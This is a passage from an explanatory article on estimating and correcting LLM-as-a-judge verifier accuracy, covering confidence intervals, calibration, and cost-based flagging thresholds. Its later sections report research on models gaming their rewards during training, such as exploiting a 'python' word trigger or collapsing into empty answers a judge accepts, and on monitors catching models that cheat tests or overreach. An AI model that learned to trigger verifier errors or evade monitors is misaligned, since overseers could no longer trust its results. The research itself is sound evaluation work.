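A TNR estimate based on 80 wrong steps has a margin of error of 9.5 points, and that uncertainty alone means the true accuracy could be anywhere from 85% to 95%. The accuracy estimate is more sensitive to errors in the TPR, where one point changes it by more than four points because most of the steps are correct.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, combine all three sources of uncertainty in one confidence interval. Leaving out a small-sample adjustment, the 95% margin is

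1.96 × √[p(1 − p) ÷ n + (1 − a)² × TNR(1 − TNR) ÷ w + a² × TPR(1 − TPR) ÷ c] ÷ J.

Here n is the number of steps the verifier checked. The *calibration set*, a small set of steps with trusted labels, contains w wrong steps and c correct ones.

If the lenient verifier checks 1,000 steps and the calibration set has 100 steps of each kind, the margin is 21 points. If people instead labelled 200 randomly chosen steps from the generator and ignored the verifier, the margin would be under 4 points, so accuracy estimates are much better without this verifier. Running it on more steps barely helps, because the margin would still be 20 points even with an unlimited number of steps.

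A more accurate verifier can improve on human labels alone. Lee and colleagues work out when this happens, assuming a large labelled set and unlimited verdicts. If the TPR and TNR are equal, both must exceed about 85% for the verifier to help. When both are 90%, it helps only if the generator's accuracy is between 17% and 83%.

On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, none of the seven judges tested was good enough, though stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, even GPT-4.1-mini was good enough, so whether a judge is good enough also depends on the task.

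#### How many labels to collect

In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 labels give an interval less than 10 points wide. That number is not a good general target because the verifier in the example has a TNR of 70% and a pass rate of 30%, so the corrected accuracy is zero and the part of the interval below zero is cut off. In their tests on Chatbot Arena, the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

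The margin also depends on how the labels are split between correct and wrong steps. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set first and using the results to split the rest. For the lenient verifier, their approximate rule assigns about 157 of 200 labels to correct steps, which reduces the margin from 21 to 18 points. A set that measures the TNR well needs many wrong steps, so it isn't the best one for estimating the accuracy of a generator that is usually right.

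Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compares the correction with *prediction-powered inference*, which copes better with a weak verifier. The version he tests starts with the share of correct steps in a human-labelled sample and adds

λ × (pass rate on all steps − pass rate on the labelled sample).

The method sets the weight λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the verdicts carry little information, λ is close to zero and the human estimate stays almost unchanged. In Fiedler's simulations, the 95% intervals from this method contained the true value about 95% of the time, whether J was high or low.

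The drawback is that the labelled steps must be a representative sample of the same generator's work. Rogan and Gladen's formula doesn't require this. Lee and colleagues show that it remains valid when the calibration set contains a larger share of errors than the real work does, provided the TPR and TNR are the same in both.

### Estimate many verifiers at once

Jain and colleagues reduce the labelling needed for each new model by fitting many generators and verifiers together. Each of their 14 models judged the feedback on student programs written by all 14, including itself, which produced 196 pass rates. Each pass rate depends on one generator's accuracy and one verifier's TPR and TNR, as in the first formula above. The researchers searched for the values of these 42 unknowns, three per model, that best fitted both the pass rates and the human labels.

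Pass rates alone can't determine how accurate the generators are, because they could be the same if every generator were slightly worse and every verifier slightly more lenient. Without labels, the method's estimate of a generator's accuracy was off by as much as 15.8 points. Labels for one generator were enough for the method to match the best voting rule, and labels for five reduced its largest error to 1.2 points.

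The 1.2-point "maximum" error is a modest result from a small test. Only six generators had human labels, so calibrating on five left one for testing. The "maximum" is therefore that one generator's error, averaged over the six possible choices. Four of the six generators also had similar accuracies, between 92.8% and 93.5%. Guessing that each generator's accuracy matched the average of the other five would have been wrong by 2.3 points on average, so using the 14 verifiers only cut the error by about half. The labels for five of the generators took about 200 hours of work.

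### When the TNR depends on the generator

Reusing one calibration set to correct scores for several generators assumes that the verifier's TPR and TNR are the same for all of them. Jain and colleagues make this assumption and acknowledge that it may be false. The own-error effect makes it false for a self-check.

Suppose the lenient verifier rejects 25% of other models' wrong steps but only 15% of its own. If 92% of its own steps are right, it will pass 94.2% of them. Correcting that pass rate with the 25% TNR gives an estimated accuracy of 96%, which implies an error rate of 4% when the true rate is 8%.

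The mistake can also reverse a comparison. If the same model were right only 90% of the time, its pass rate would be 94.0% and its corrected score would be 95%. Another model that was right 92% of the time would get a corrected score of 92%, so the worse model would appear to be three points better.

Fiedler found a reversal like this in real data. He compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, using two judges. These are the values of J for each model's answers:

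| Subject and judge | Gemma 3's answers | Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, where the rates differed most, using the same calibration for both models gave the wrong winner with high confidence. Gemma 4's J was low on Gemma 3's answers, probably because those answers were harder to judge. Favouritism towards a related model is a less likely explanation, since Mistral Large, which is unrelated, had almost as large a gap.

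Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each generator and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. An interval that includes zero does not prove that the rates match. For Mistral Large in mathematics, the interval ran from −0.25 to +0.02, so the difference could still be large.

The calibration set for a self-check should therefore contain the model's own steps, judged in the same conversation layout as in the finished system. A corrected accuracy above 100% or below 0% is a warning that the calibration rates may not fit the steps being checked. Suppose the verifier's TPR is also higher on its own work, at 97% instead of 95%. Its pass rate will then be 96.0%, and correcting that with the old rates gives an accuracy of 105%.

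### Set the bar by what each mistake costs

Knowing the rates doesn't tell the builder how strict the verifier should be. That depends on what happens after each kind of mistake. Write q for the chance that a step is wrong. Accepting the step has an expected cost of q × (cost of a miss), and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − q) × (cost of a false alarm). Flagging is cheaper when

q > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

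If missing an error is as bad as flagging a correct step, the verifier should flag any step that is more likely wrong than right. If missing an error is nine times as bad, it should flag any step with more than a 10% chance of being wrong.

The cost of a miss in this formula is the extra cost compared with catching the error. Suppose a person needs 5 minutes to review a flagged step, whether or not it is wrong, and 2 hours to fix an error that gets through. A miss then takes 115 minutes more than a catch, and the threshold is 5 ÷ 120, or about 4%.

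The same reasoning can be used to choose between verifiers. Per 1,000 steps, the lenient verifier has 60 misses and 46 false alarms. A stricter one with a TPR of 80% and a TNR of 70% has 24 misses and 184 false alarms. The table gives the total cost of each option, counting one false alarm as 1:

| Cost of a miss | Accept everything | Lenient verifier | Stricter verifier | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
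| 1 | 80 | 106 | 208 | 920 |
| 3 | 240 | 226 | 256 | 920 |
| 10 | 800 | 646 | 424 | 920 |
| 50 | 4,000 | 3,046 | 1,384 | 920 |

The stricter verifier prevents 36 misses but raises 138 more false alarms, so it is the better choice when a miss is more than about 3.8 times (138 ÷ 36) as bad as a false alarm. The lenient verifier is the best option only when a miss is between 2.3 and 3.8 times as bad. Below that range, having no check is better. When a miss is more than about 31 times as bad, neither verifier is good enough, and a person should review every step.

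These limits depend on how often the generator is wrong. If 40% of its steps were wrong, the stricter verifier would be better even if a miss were only half as harmful as a false alarm. If 1% were wrong, a miss would have to be 33 times as harmful. A bar that suits one version of a generator may therefore be too strict for a more accurate successor, unless the remaining errors are also more harmful.

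Jin and colleagues argue that a false acceptance is the more dangerous mistake in medicine because it endorses a wrong finding. But their main measure, balanced accuracy, gives the false acceptance and false alarm rates equal weight, and they don't quantify the harm of either mistake. At an error rate of 8%, their MirageCheck repair is worthwhile only if a false acceptance does more than about 7.4 times as much harm as a false alarm (155 extra false alarms ÷ 21 extra errors caught).

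#### Why the threshold needs calibrated confidence

The rule needs a probability for each step, but an accept-or-reject verdict sorts steps into only two groups. With the lenient verifier, 6.4% of accepted steps and 30% of rejected steps are wrong. If the threshold is 4%, both groups are above it, so the rule flags every step. Some accepted steps may be much less likely to be wrong than others, but the verdict doesn't show which.

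A verifier that gives a probability can separate them if its probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that about 10% of the steps it gives a 10% chance of being wrong really are wrong. A lenient verifier is likely to be overconfident. Suppose a miss does 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, which puts the threshold at 5%. The verifier gives each of 1,000 steps a 2% chance of being wrong, but 100 of them are wrong. The builder follows the rule and accepts them all, and the 100 misses do as much harm as 1,900 false alarms. Flagging every step would have caused 900 false alarms and no misses.

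To correct the scores, the builder groups labelled steps by the verifier's stated confidence, measures the share of steps in each group that are wrong, and uses that share in place of the stated number. This takes many labels in the groups with low error rates, where the decisions are made. If 4% of the steps in a group are wrong, the builder needs about 400 labelled steps in that group to measure the share to within 2 percentage points.

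The shares also have to be adjusted if the labelled set has a higher proportion of errors than real work does. Suppose half of the labelled steps are wrong, and a certain confidence score in that set means an 80% chance of error, or odds of 4 to 1. If only 8% of steps in real work are wrong, the odds of an error before any check are 8 to 92 instead of 1 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 4 gives about 0.35 to 1, so the same score means a 26% chance of error in real work.

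### What happens to a missed error

A missed error can do more harm than expected when the verdict feeds back into the system. Jin and colleagues ran a five-round loop in which the model received each verdict and its explanation before answering again. Depending on the dataset, 66.9–96.0% of initially wrong answers ended up both wrong and accepted. Across all the settings in a matched comparison, 87.7% of initially wrong answers led to at least one false acceptance during the five rounds. MirageCheck reduced this to 42.7%.

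MirageCheck halved the false acceptances, but average accuracy barely changed, so the experiment doesn't show that false acceptances stopped the models from correcting themselves. The models probably couldn't solve many of these questions even after an answer was rejected. Rejection is still useful because the system can send the question to a person, whereas nobody will look again at an accepted answer.

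Accuracy fell slightly with the plain check, and one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, accounts for about half of the difference between the two checks. The wording of the request may also have contributed to the fall, because it asked for "a corrected answer" whatever the verdict. Jin and colleagues describe an earlier two-dataset version of the test as a limited stress test, not evidence that every feedback loop makes a system worse.

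#### When training rewards the error

In training, a false acceptance can change the model itself. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) studies this on programming tasks, where an incorrect solution can pass incomplete tests and earn a reward. In a common training method, the model writes several solutions to a problem, the verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the solutions with above-average rewards more likely.

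Suppose four of eight solutions are right, and a lenient verifier accepts those four and three of the wrong ones. The average reward is 0.875. Each accepted solution scores 0.125 above the average, so training reinforces the three wrong solutions as much as the four right ones. It discourages only the rejected solution, which scores 0.875 below the average.

Training still moves in the right direction overall. On average, wrong solutions score 0.125 below the overall mean and right ones score 0.125 above it. With a perfect verifier, both gaps would be 0.5, so the signal is a quarter as strong, which matches this verifier's J of 0.25.

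If the false acceptances are random, a weaker signal may do little harm. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports training runs on programming tasks with deliberately corrupted rewards. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, raising the false-acceptance rate from 5% to 50% lowered the best test score only from 0.892 to 0.878. However, most settings had only one run, and the best scores fell in a narrow range across all settings. Even when both rates were 50%, so that the reward carried no information, the best score was 0.781.

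Errors that the model can learn to trigger are much worse. In an arithmetic experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, the verifier wrongly rewarded answers that contained the word "python". Training with this verifier gave 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% when the reward was clean. A trigger that worked only half the time didn't do this much damage because using it brought too little reward. In another study they cite, a model judge supplied the reward and 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

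A low false-acceptance rate at the start of training doesn't guarantee that a verifier is safe to train against. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested a verifier that accepted wrong answers if they were close enough to the right number, then restricted it to accepting only those that were too high, or only those that were too low. This halved the range of wrong answers that could pass, but training went worse, probably because the model learned to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

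A self-check's errors are probably not random, because a model often repeats its own mistakes when it checks its work. The closest evidence in Gupta and Joshi's survey comes from a study that used a model's own wrong answers as the answer key. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell steadily as the share of these labels grew. Replacing all the correct labels lowered accuracy by 9.0 points, which is serious but not a collapse. However, about 16% of the labels meant to be wrong were actually right.

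### What false alarms cost

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) show in *AutoMonitor-Bench* that flagging more responses to avoid damaging misses can have drawbacks when models monitor other models for misbehaviour. They tested 22 models on 1,505 pairs of responses, each with one bad and one harmless response to the same request. The bad responses included insecure code, answers swayed by a misleading hint, and attempts to cheat a test. The *miss rate* is the false-acceptance rate, here the share of bad responses that the monitor passed.

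Models with lower miss rates tended to have higher false-alarm rates, with a correlation of −0.54. According to the fitted line, a monitor that misses 10% of bad responses flags about 45% of harmless ones, while a monitor that misses 60% flags about 24%. The correlation is moderate, and some models were worse than others on both measures, so choosing a better model can reduce both kinds of mistake. The study mostly covered cheaper models, so it provides limited evidence about the strongest monitors.

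Changing the prompt often reduced one kind of mistake but increased the other. When the monitor had to quote evidence for anything it flagged, it missed fewer safety violations but raised many more false alarms. The same requirement made little difference for responses swayed by a hint.

Fine-tuning could produce a verifier that looked excellent on one measure and was nearly useless overall. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on several kinds of misbehaviour. These are the results for the version trained on question-answering examples with misleading hints:

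| Test | Miss rate, before → after | False-alarm rate, before → after | J, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 59% → 21% | 29% → 67% | 0.12 → 0.12 |
| Harmful answers | 17% → 2% | 51% → 93% | 0.32 → 0.05 |
| Hints, question answering | 54% → 5% | 5% → 66% | 0.41 → 0.29 |
| Hints, reasoning | 62% → 2% | 6% → 85% | 0.32 → 0.13 |
| Cheating in code | 49% → 7% | 35% → 89% | 0.16 → 0.04 |
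| Cheating in question answering | 33% → 1% | 11% → 64% | 0.56 → 0.35 |

The miss rate fell on every test, but J, calculated here from the miss and false-alarm rates, never improved. The model had mainly learned to flag more often. Training on insecure code led to no misses and 3% false alarms on more insecure code, but raised the miss rate for cheating in code from 49% to 86%.

False alarms become a bigger problem when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 responses are bad. A monitor that misses 10% of bad responses and flags 45% of harmless ones catches 90 bad responses and raises about 45,000 false alarms, so about one alarm in 500 is real. The harmless responses in AutoMonitor-Bench often answer risky requests, so the false-alarm rate on everyday work should be lower. An early version of Claude Code's auto mode blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and 83% of overreaching ones. At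 the same base rate, it would catch 83 bad actions and raise about 400 false alarms. A person could review that many, though people who approve one harmless request after another tend to stop looking closely.

The cost rule assumes that somebody reviews every flag. If reviewers don't have time for that, a stricter verifier may help them find almost no additional errors. In the example with 1,000 steps, the stricter verifier flags 240 steps, of which 56 are wrong, and the lenient one flags 66, of which 20 are wrong. If the team can review only 100 steps and accepts the rest unreviewed, checking a random 100 of the stricter verifier's flags finds about 23 errors. Checking all 66 of the lenient verifier's flags and a random 34 of the steps it accepted finds about 22.
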